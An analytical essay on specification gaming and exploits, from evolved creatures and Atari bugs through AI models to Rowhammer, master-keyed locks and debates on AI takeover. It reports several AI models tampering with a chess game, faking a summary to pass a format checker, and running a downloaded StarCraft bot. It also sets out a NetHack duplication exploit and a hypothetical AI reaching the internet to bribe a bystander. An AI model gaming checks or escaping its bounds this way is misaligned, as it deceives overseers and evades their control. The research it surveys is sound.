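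Specification gaming doesn't always involve a glitch. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems Karl Sims ran into in the 1990s while evolving simulated creatures. Sims scored some of them by their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead they became tall and rigid and fell over, because a falling creature moves quickly. The simulator computed the fall correctly, so the fault was in the score. Sims scored other creatures on swimming, and they gained speed by exploiting an error in the simulator's calculations, as speedrunners exploit a glitch.

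### Simulated creatures and faulty physics

Sims used *digital evolution*, in which a program creates a population of random designs, then repeatedly scores them and copies the best with small random changes. The creatures sensed the state of their own limbs and applied forces at their joints. Neither the creatures nor the program that bred them examined the simulator's code.

The simulator advanced time in short steps and treated motion as steady within each step. This works well for slow movements, but the errors add up for fast ones. Creatures that twitched small body parts quickly gained energy from the errors and shot through the water.

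Several other cases in the collection closely resemble game glitches:

- **Sinking into the ground.** A simulator of soft robots saved computing time by using longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Tiny robots evolved whose lowest cells sank into the ground between two checks. The simulator pushed them out again, much as *Super Mario Bros.* pushes Mario out of a block, and the robots vibrated their way across the floor.
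- **A force too large to store.** In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a ship, with a penalty for violent forces. Some solutions produced a force so large that the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator gave them a perfect score.
- **A move too far away.** Students at the University of Texas wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making its first move an enormous distance away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

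These stories come from many laboratories, but we can't use them to estimate how common such behaviour is. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes, which left out cases where the simulator worked as intended, and then chose the best of the 90 submissions.

Most of these tricks would also fail outside the simulator. Real water doesn't supply free energy to a creature that twitches, and a real aircraft would not survive the force that Feldt's software applied. In another story, physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model, the program broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. Search is evidently good at finding places where a program differs from physics, but that doesn't mean physics has similar gaps.

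### A million points in *Qbert*

In 2018 a search of this kind found a bug in *Qbert*, an old commercial arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play the Atari version. The networks saw only small greyscale images of the screen, four at a time, and chose joystick movements.

Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, written together as θ. In every round, the training program made 798 copies of the current network, added random changes to each, and let each copy play one game. It then combined the changes from the 50 copies with the highest scores:

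θ(new) = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the random change in the best copy, ε₂ the change in the next best, and so on. The weights w give better copies more influence, and σ sets the size of the changes. The method uses the score only to rank the copies, so it treats points from a bug the same as points the designers meant to award.

A thousand rounds of this take 798,000 games. Each training run had 400 processors for ten hours and could reach thousands of rounds.

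In *Qbert*, one trained network finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to almost a million. The researchers did not know why. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score by a program was around 24,000, and the game's score counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. The game's original developers, who had made a different version, hadn't known about the bug either.

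The network could not use the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how they began. The best of three training runs averaged 263,242 points over its test games, while the others averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, so the network probably learned to use the bug in only the best run.

A second odd strategy from the same experiments shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has found a glitch. The agent jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is close, and the enemy follows it and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the agent loses a life but earns enough points to win another, which sounds like clever play within the rules. Lehman and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the lost life.

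### Hide-and-seek on a moving box

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders got a point while they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers got the opposite score. Each agent observed the positions and speeds of whatever was in view in front of it, and 30 sensors measured distances around it. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

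After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. Within 10 million more games, the hiders were locking the ramps away at the edge of the area. The researchers expected the contest to end there.

The contest between hiders and seekers continued because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with any agent holding it. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, hold on to it, and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

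Baker and colleagues list box riding among the "small inaccuracies" that agents were good at exploiting. Some hiders also left the playing area and sheltered behind boxes, although they lost 10 points if they went too far outside it.

Agents that knew nothing about the simulator's code found a use for a mechanic that its designers had overlooked. They needed an enormous number of games to do so, though the simulator could run well over 100 million in a day and a half. Baker and colleagues also thought that agents would probably not develop any strategies in this world beyond the six they had seen.

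### SpeedrunBench: better routes, no new glitches

Unlike these earlier agents, language models have been trained on text about games, programming and often speedrunning itself. SpeedrunBench, which Fujinuma and colleagues published in October 2026, tests what these models can do when speed is the goal. It uses nine games, including *Super Mario Bros.*, *Pokémon Red and Blue*, *Mario Kart 64* and three open-source games that resemble them. (Their September draft listed a tenth, the shooting game *Wolfenstein 3D*.) Most tasks cover only part of a game, such as the first level or a single race.

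In the *online* setting, the model sees the current screen and chooses the next few button presses. In the *offline* settings, it writes a list of button presses for the whole task, much as people do for a tool-assisted speedrun. A program plays the list back and reports how many frames it took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got. The model then edits the list and tries again, normally for 200 turns. The model starts either from scratch or from a *seed*, a slow run that already works.

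In online play, the models were much slower than the human record of about 40,435 frames for earning the first badge in *Pokémon*. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6-sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, got stuck early in the game.

The offline results depended heavily on the starting point and on how often a model could test its ideas. Fujinuma and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which models could try up to 200 lists within each turn before submitting one. These are the frame counts for the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*:

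| Model | From scratch | From a seed of 9,498 frames | From the same seed, with up to 200 tests per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.2 | Did not finish | 8,887 | 2,228 |

A slow seed run held the models back because they made small edits to it and kept its basic route, although most of them could build a much faster run from scratch. With more tests, they moved away from that route, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record.

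On the first level of *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record, at 2,314 frames, after testing about 220,000 lists over 114 hours. The Game Boy, like the original Nintendo console, allows 144 button combinations per frame, so a run of 2,314 frames has 144²³¹⁴ possible lists, a number with almost 5,000 digits. The model could test only a tiny fraction of them, so it had to choose sensibly which to try.

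The paper reports no new glitches in any game, and the improvements look like better routes and fewer mistakes. The September draft attributes one large gain in *SuperTux* to removing most of the deaths in the seed. In *Mario Kart 64*, the record run uses a known shortcut that skips most of the track, but every model drove the long way round. No model finished that race without a seed.

The models could improve runs that were already very good, but only slightly. GPT-5.6-sol received a 2003 tool-assisted run of the whole of *Super Mario Bros.*, which takes 18,834 frames. After 200 turns, it had saved three frames, or a twentieth of a second. In another experiment, merging two near-optimal runs saved 26 frames over the faster one. The 2003 run was no longer the best known, so improving it doesn't show that the model could beat today's human experts.

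The design makes glitches hard to find. Human glitch hunters watch the game's memory and follow up anything strange. A model gets back little more than success and a frame count, so a list that makes the game behave oddly but doesn't reach the goal looks like an ordinary failure. A search for the lowest frame count would also have discarded the code-execution glitch that players found in *Super Mario Bros.* in 2026, because using it is slower than playing normally.

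It would also be hard to tell whether a model that used a famous glitch had discovered or remembered it. Fujinuma and colleagues tried to measure the effect of prior knowledge by comparing *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, an obscure open-source game of the same type. No model improved the *Pokémon* seed by more than 1%, while GLM 5.3 improved the *Tuxemon* seed by 6.9%. However, four of the ten models never submitted a *Tuxemon* run that reached the goal. A model's performance on one game barely predicted its performance on the other.

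### A crash in *NetHack*

A model that has a game's source code can look for glitches without playing. Thacker reports a case from August 2026 in *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*. It is a single first-person account, though an unusually detailed one.

*NetHack* is a dungeon game that runs in a text window, and its code is public. Thacker, who plays the game and also looks for security flaws, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue search for a useful bug. Within a few hours, the model found a way to crash the game at any time.

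The bug was that the program treated window widths above 32,767 columns as negative numbers, as *Super Mario 64* does with Mario's position. A width of 65,529 became 65,529 − 65,536 = −7. The program then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. Changing the width to 65,529 and back reliably crashed the game.

A crash at the right moment lets a player copy items. When the hero goes to another level, the program saves the old level and, a little later, updates its general record, which includes the hero's possessions. The player drops an item, takes the stairs and crashes the game between these two steps. When the program recovers, it combines the new record of the level, where the item is on the floor, with the old general record, where the hero is still carrying it. The hero can then go back and pick up the second copy. The *Pokémon Red* team's reset in the middle of a save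 worked in a similar way.

By reading the code, the model found that changing the size of the window is an input to *NetHack*. This was the most useful action, but a description of the game would leave it out. It is a small example of what the inference about the physical world predicts.

People still did much of the work. Thacker chose the game and the kind of bug to look for, and a very experienced player had asked a year earlier whether the width of the window could cause trouble. Thacker used the trick on a public server to copy wands that grant wishes. Other players noticed how many wishes were being made and complained. The developers fixed the bug, then fixed a way around their first fix, before Thacker could carry out the best plan for scoring points, which was to copy valuable crystals. Thacker still had enough magic left to summon crowds of krakens and kill them for experience,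 and reached first place on the server's leaderboard for the latest version with 29,926,212 points. The server's operators let the score stand.

### Models that tamper with the contest

Thacker asked for a bug, but models sometimes go around a task without being asked. The best-known example is a chess study published in 2025 by Palisade Research, a group that investigates dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade asked reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to win against a strong chess program. Some of them tampered with the game instead of playing it. They could change the position directly because they had access to the computer running the game.

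Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues regard the chess study as a single toy setting, and built eight more settings to measure the tendency more broadly. In one, a model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model has information showing that the program checking its work looks only for an answer in the right format. In a recorded example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program, and wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a coding problem comes with one incorrect test, and writing code that passes that test too counts as gaming the specification.

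Every leading model they tested did this at least occasionally in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the effect of training. The researchers compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. The later model gamed its specifications more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting them abandon the task, reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

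The researchers deliberately made the exploits in these settings easy, relying on weak checks rather than hidden bugs. The experiments measure how willing a model is to take an unintended route it can plainly see, but provide little evidence of how well it could find one that nobody knows about.

A report from October 2026 describes a case similar to the chess study. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026), the model downloaded a leading *StarCraft* program written by people and ran it during a tournament. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) treats this as cheating. The model could do this without a fault in *StarCraft* because its computer could download and run other software.

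### Attempts, scores and access to code

The experiments differ a great deal in what the agents could see and how often they could try:

| Case | Information available to the agent | Attempts | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qbert* | Images of the screen | 798 games per round of training | Points |
| Hide-and-seek | Positions, speeds and distances | 380 million games before box riding | Staying hidden, or finding the hiders |
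| SpeedrunBench, offline | Whether a run reached the goal, and its length or progress | 200 turns, sometimes with up to 200 tests in each | Fewer frames |
| *NetHack* | The source code | A few hours of searching | A usable crash |

Every agent that succeeded had a clear measure of success and was free to fail many times. The *Qbert* and hide-and-seek agents succeeded without access to the code, but for an agent that had it, access may have replaced a great many attempts. The *NetHack* model found in hours the kind of flaw that blind search might never reach, because randomly changing the player's moves would not set the window to 65,529 columns.

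That comparison is suggestive at best, because the *NetHack* model also benefited from years of progress in AI, and its training would have taught it a great deal about software flaws. To isolate the value of access to the code, someone would have to test the same model on the same game with and without it. Searches of other software, such as the Linux kernel, show that models can find bugs on a large scale, but they don't make this comparison either.

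The evidence about attempts is stronger, because SpeedrunBench compared the same models on the same level with the same seed. When the models could run up to 200 tests per turn, their runs were four to five times as fast. The extra tests led to better play, however, and we don't know whether even more tests would have produced a glitch.

Failed attempts also had few consequences. A hide-and-seek agent could lose a hundred million games without damaging anything, and a *SuperTux* run that ended in a pit used only a moment of computing time. Thacker's run on the public *NetHack* server was riskier, because each use of the trick gave other people another chance to notice it.

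## Physical cases: devices that do more than their design says

Karl Sims's simulated creatures swam by twitching, which works only in a simulator with faulty physics. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, ran the same kind of search on a real chip, so simulator errors could not affect the result. The search still produced a circuit that worked in ways the chip's designers had not planned.

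### A circuit with unconnected parts that mattered

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip that a computer can reconfigure by writing bits to the chip's memory. The chip has 64 × 64 cells, each of which connects to its four neighbours and can perform a simple logical operation on their signals. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner, where 1,800 bits determine what the cells do and how they connect.

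The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the signal would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor any components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

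The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. It then bred a new set of 50, mostly from the better circuits. The search ran for 5,000 rounds, or 250,000 trials, and took two to three weeks at about five seconds per trial. The chip suited this search because no arrangement of its cells could damage it, and a reset cleared it before every trial.

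After 220 rounds, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output. At about round 2,550, it was producing waveforms that, Thompson wrote, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about round 4,100, it worked perfectly.

The cells are small groups of transistors. Digital designers normally keep transistors fully on or fully off, so they can think in ones and zeros and ignore the voltages in between. The search had no such restriction, and the strange waveforms suggest that the circuit relied on those voltages.

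To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no chain of connections to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

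The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

Chips of the same model differ slightly, so Thompson expected a circuit like this to depend on the particular chip. The paper's test used another corner of the same chip, not a second chip. The best circuit scored about 7% lower there. Another circuit from the final 50 came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more rounds restored perfect performance.

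### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, later tried to evolve an *oscillator*, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in any combination. Bird and Layzell describe the result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

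The target was 25 kHz. If a circuit's output had a frequency above 60 Hz, its score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. The constant k sets the weight given to frequency. The second part of the score is highest for a steady signal at exactly 25 kHz. Layzell included a because random circuits almost never oscillate, and the search needed something to reward at the start, so a circuit could also earn points for amplifying noise.

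Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. These signals stayed steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. This was specification gaming, because the score measured the frequency of the output but not where the signal came from.

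Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody had considered part of the experiment. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because current flowed to earth through it. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

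Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio. The writer of a simulation must decide in advance how the surroundings can affect the device, and nobody would have thought to include the PCs. This supports the idea that a physical setting offers options missing from any model of it. But an option is hard to rely on if it disappears when someone unplugs a soldering iron, and an agent would probably have to find it by experimenting on the equipment itself.

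### Rowhammer: reading memory until it changes

Proofs about software usually assume that the hardware works correctly. *Rowhammer* is a way for ordinary software to make memory chips malfunction.

A computer's main memory stores each binary digit as electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. To read from a row, the memory first opens it by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Opening and closing a row many times makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its digit flips.

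In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and caused bit flips in 110 (85%). Every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. In the worst case, 139,000 reads were enough to flip a bit. A row can open about once every 50 nanoseconds, so this many reads takes about 7 milliseconds, well within the time between refreshes.

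A short program that needed no special permissions also caused flips on ordinary Intel and AMD computers. It read alternately from two rows, which forced the memory to keep opening and closing them. A version that read from a single row caused no flips, because that row stayed open.

Programmers rely on memory to follow two rules: reading should not change any data, and writing should change only the address written to. Kim and colleagues showed that Rowhammer violates both. One program can therefore corrupt another program's data just by reading its own.

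Manufacturers had known since the first commercial chip of this type that cells could disturb one another, and Intel was filing patents on "row hammer" by 2012, but manufacturers may not have seen it as a way to attack computers. eWeek reports that Google researchers used Rowhammer to gain higher privileges on a test system and suggested that vendors had perhaps considered it "only a reliability issue". Mutlu and Kim, in *RowHammer*, call it perhaps the first circuit-level fault to create a widespread security problem. They also note that the flips occur at predictable places. This gives a real attacker something like the power of Dullien's imaginary one, who can flip a single chosen digit, but the real attacker has much less freedom to choose.

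The industry first responded with *targeted refresh*, which is meant to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Manufacturers adopted it widely in DDR4 and DDR5, two recent generations of memory. According to *ARTA* (2026), an April 2024 update to the DDR5 standard added a more precise method, which counts how often each row opens. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) reports that this counting is optional and slows the computer by 8.4% on average, even when nobody is attacking it. Existing modules may remain in use for another decade.

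In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published an attack called Phoenix that gets past the protections in DDR5 memory. It caused bit flips in all 15 memory modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reports that Phoenix took full control of an ordinary PC with default settings in 109 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the researchers used only one AMD platform. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists SK Hynix modules made from January 2021 to December 2024 as affected.

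Graphics processors are also vulnerable to Rowhammer attacks. Amir's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that Nvidia had spent a year recommending error correction, which stores extra digits so that the hardware can detect and repair bit flips. In August 2026, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported an attack that defeats error correction on Nvidia workstation cards and takes over the computer containing the card.

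By October 2026, AMD had released firmware that lets computers refresh DDR5 memory in a safer but potentially slower way. Antipov reports that the change can make some manually tuned memory unstable, and that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack outside the laboratory. Attackers may have easier options, because ordinary software contains many flaws.

None of these measures removes the cause. *JENGA* (2026) explains that eliminating the vulnerability would require replacing the memory chips, and *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that susceptibility has increased as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. The counters also give attackers a new target, because protective refreshes make the memory pause. *JENGA* describes how to exploit these pauses to disrupt systems that depend on predictable timing.

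### A lock that accepts too many keys

Thompson's circuit relied on details of one piece of silicon, but a flaw in a common design can affect nearly every copy. In an ordinary door lock, the key lifts a row of pins, each cut at a certain height. The lock turns only if every cut lines up with the edge of the rotating part. A lock with P pins and D possible depths for each pin has Dᴾ possible keys. Robinson (2003), in *Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks Fall to Cryptographic Attack*, gives a typical range of 4⁴ to 10⁷, which is usually too many to try by hand.

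Offices and colleges often want a master key that opens every door. The usual method is to cut some or all of the pins in each lock at a second height. The designers intend each lock to open for only two keys, its own and the master. But Blaze (2002) points out in *Cryptology and Physical Security* that the pins work independently, so the lock also opens for any key that combines cuts from those two. A lock with five pins, each cut at two heights, opens for 2⁵ = 32 keys.

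Someone with an ordinary key and access to its lock can therefore learn about the master key one pin at a time. This takes at most P × (D − 1) trials, because the possibilities for different pins add up instead of multiplying:

| Pins | Depths | Possible keys | Most trials needed, one pin at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 12 |
| 6 | 7 | 117,649 | 36 |
| 7 | 10 | 10,000,000 | 63 |

Blaze (2003) says in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, a fact sheet for the public, that fewer than 50 trials are typically enough. With the owners' permission, Blaze tested the method on ten systems in schools, universities and businesses, and it worked every time.

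Some locks avoid the problem with a second rotating part, which gives the master key a separate line. All the pins have to line up on the same line, so mixtures don't work. Robinson reports that lockmakers developed this design to allow more elaborate systems of master keys, not to stop this attack. It costs more than the standard design, and Blaze never encountered it in the tests. Like Dullien's two password servers, the two kinds of lock do the same job, but only one of them gives away its secret. (The safer design is easier to defeat in another way, by taking a lock apart without having its ordinary key.)

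Blaze had understood the mechanics of locks for years without noticing the flaw. It became obvious almost immediately once Blaze thought of a lock as a computing device and asked whether someone could test parts of its secret separately. Others had already found it. Angry locksmiths wrote to say that everyone in the trade knew, and whenever Blaze talked to a group of computer scientists, one would admit to having used the flaw to get a master key to a college dormitory.

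*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on how hackers think, uses the lock as an example of looking past a system's surface to the parts underneath. Blaze's account suggests something slightly different, because a more abstract description of the lock helped reveal the flaw after thinking about the metal in more detail had not.

### Exploiting a design and discovering an effect

Engineers have to leave some physics out of their designs. Thompson explains that designing the evolved circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers instead divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another. The logical description of Thompson's chip leaves out in-between voltages, and the programmer's picture of memory leaves out leaking charge. The lock differs a little, because its designers overlooked a consequence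 of the pins working independently. An electronic lock with the same logic would have the same flaw.

Known physical laws explain what all of these devices did. Radio waves and electromagnetic coupling were familiar long before anyone built the equipment, but people had not expected them to matter there.

*Exploiting a design* means using behaviour that an artefact is capable of but its designers' description leaves out. *Discovering an effect* means learning something about nature that nobody knew. A river has no designer, so nothing it does can be a glitch. If someone discovers that it behaves unexpectedly, the mistake was in people's understanding of it.

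Rowhammer attacks exploit the fact that reading memory can change it, even though its designers promised it wouldn't. Researchers are still learning about the physical effect behind these attacks. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reports that earlier physical models of the effect did not match important measurements, such as the direction in which bits flip and how many times a row has to open before the first flip.

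Trial and error can also find uses for material that has no intended function, so those uses violate no intention. Bird and Layzell describe a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, which consisted of electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution. Currents between the electrodes made threads of iron grow, and Pask supplied more current when the device responded usefully. In about half a day, it grew a structure that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Pask grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity.

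The essay on hackers, *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, makes a stronger claim, that unintended ways into a system must exist unless engineers carefully remove them. It argues that properties like "permission" don't exist at the level of bits or atoms. That isn't enough to support the conclusion, because a wall stops people even though no single atom in it is solid. Whether there is a way through the wall depends on how someone built it. The essay gives an example of a wall that failed. To get past a guarded hotel door, the burglar Bill Mason used a drywall knife to cut through the back of a closet in the next room.

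People also built most of what an AI system would deal with in a city or a data centre, so there is good reason to expect more gaps of this kind. Glitches are much weaker evidence of how many useful effects remain undiscovered in nature, because nature has no design to compare it with.

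## Whether a world without a rulebook offers every possible action

People are constantly unable to do things that physics allows, and an AI system might be too, even if physics is the only absolute limit. This is a problem for the inference that a capable AI agent has every option physics permits because nothing else can make an action impossible. That inference generalises from cases like the burglar who cut through the back of a hotel closet, which the architects hadn't thought of as a route.

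### Logical chess and physical chess

The case for the inference begins with Yudkowsky's thought experiment about *logical* games, in which the universe has shrunk to the board and two players, and the rules are its unalterable laws of physics. Nobody can bribe or drug an opponent in logical chess because that universe contains no money or drugs, but a room where people play physical chess may contain both.

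Physical chess is an example of a *rich domain*, a setting that meets two conditions. Its options are too many and too irregular for us to search fully, and what we know about its mechanics doesn't let us rule outcomes out. Logical chess meets only the first condition. Nobody can search all its possible games, but we can prove that a bishop starting on a white square will never reach a black one. Physical chess also meets the second condition, because no such proof could show that a player will never take a bribe.

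Supporters of the inference hold that almost all real problems belong to rich domains, because most things in the world affect many other things. Yudkowsky notes that even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. He has to use logical noughts and crosses as his example of an indisputably narrow game.

The pebble's pull on the Moon is real, but too weak for anyone to use. A one-kilogram stone gives the Moon an acceleration of about 4.5 × 10⁻²⁸ metres per second squared. If the stone pulled in one direction for a whole year, it would move the Moon by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ metres, which is hundreds of times smaller than an atom. Everything may interact with everything else, but an interaction gives an agent an option only if the agent can get a useful result from it.

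Richness also limits what we can predict. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easily containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

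Noughts and crosses is simple enough that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. According to the same entry, this holds only while the player is confined to moves within the game. A program that could use its transistors as a radio might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

### Looking past "locked" and "permitted"

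A second argument for the inference comes from *unseeing*, the term *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* uses for the hacker's habit of looking past labels like "locked" and "permitted" to the parts underneath. For example, the physicist Richard Feynman ignored the locks on drawers at Los Alamos and took out classified papers by reaching in from underneath.

The essay also applies this to people. A guard at an office entrance follows the rule "if the visitor has a laminated badge, let them in", so someone with a piece of plastic and the right words can walk in.

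Whole institutions have similar weaknesses. An attacker on a computer network may use a minor permission to get into another person's account, then use that account's permissions to reach something more valuable. Similarly, an official who gains control of the office that investigates misconduct can falsify its findings about himself. On this view, civilisation is full of such weaknesses, and a capable agent would see many more of them than we do.

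The comparison with software is weaker here. A program in the same state always responds to the same input in the same way, but a guard who has let in one impostor may remember the face, phone upstairs or start checking names. Examples of successful trickery are also a biased sample, like the anecdotes about digital evolution, because people rarely write about impostors who failed to get in.

The idea that civilisation is full of loopholes draws on two kinds of evidence. People can cheat institutions, and they also built civilisation by exploiting nature. They burned plants to make steam, used steam to do work, and eventually made sand into computers. This history of invention is better evidence that physics permits powerful things nobody has thought of. But those discoveries took many generations and an enormous number of experiments, whereas a fraudster may only need to know how one office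 works.

### Beating a stronger player with an extra queen

Handicap games of chess let us see which conclusions about intelligence depend on a closed set of rules. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, describes playing the chess program Stockfish after removing some of its pieces. titotal is an amateur with a rating of about 1,100. A master has about 2,200, and Stockfish has an estimated 3,549. The usual formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

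1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the difference in rating. For a difference of 2,449 points, that is about one in 1.3 million.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mainly by exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Players conventionally value a queen at 9 points, a rook at 5, a bishop or knight at 3 and a pawn at 1, so titotal began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the score would be 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%. Each exchange also left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

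titotal concludes that some imbalances of resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome, so a more intelligent AI would not obviously defeat humanity. It might still depend on people for electricity, for example, while all the world's armed forces opposed it.

The necessary head start depends heavily on the program, however. People have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that these versions had played more than a million such games, and estimates how strong a person must be to break even with them:

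| Pieces missing | titotal (about 1,100) against Stockfish | Rating needed to break even with Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 of 10 | Close to 2,400, in fast games |
| Rook | Won about 2% | About 2,400, in slow games |
| Knight | Lost every game | About 2,600, in slow games |

In the Jerusalem tournament, people had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. With an extra rook, they won 5 games, drew 8 and lost 18. Everyone who won played with at least 97% accuracy, as Stockfish measured it.

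In a later challenge, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried it, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. Each side had three minutes per game, plus one second per move. In games without the extra second, Leela performed more than 100 rating points better, although the players had also had less practice when they played those games.

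Stockfish and Leela played by the same rules, so titotal's result was partly due to Stockfish itself, and even in a closed game it was easy to overestimate how much protection a queen gives.

Some of titotal's conclusions also depend on the rules being closed:

- **The head start lasts.** Exchanging pieces works because neither side can bring in new ones, except by taking a pawn across the board. An AI system that began with few resources could earn or steal more.
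- **Everyone can see the position.** Stockfish can't conceal a rook or pretend that the game hasn't started. titotal concedes that secrets, betrayal and new technology would all favour the more intelligent side.
- **Neither side can leave the game.** This protects the program too. A person who is losing to Stockfish could close the laptop, which is not a legal move in chess.

A more modest conclusion, which doesn't depend on the rules of chess, is that skill needs some means of acting. An AI system connected to nothing can't use its intelligence, however great, to affect the world.

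### Four filters

An action must meet four conditions before an agent can usefully take it, and all four still apply without a rulebook.

| Filter | What it asks | An action that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Can anything at all do this? | Turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals |
| Reach | Can this agent do it, with its body and resources? | Moving the Moon noticeably by throwing a pebble |
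| Discovery | Can the agent find out that it works? | Cooling a house in the tenth century with an air conditioner |
| Cost | Is the result worth the effort and risk? | Paying $20,000 for a win at noughts and crosses |

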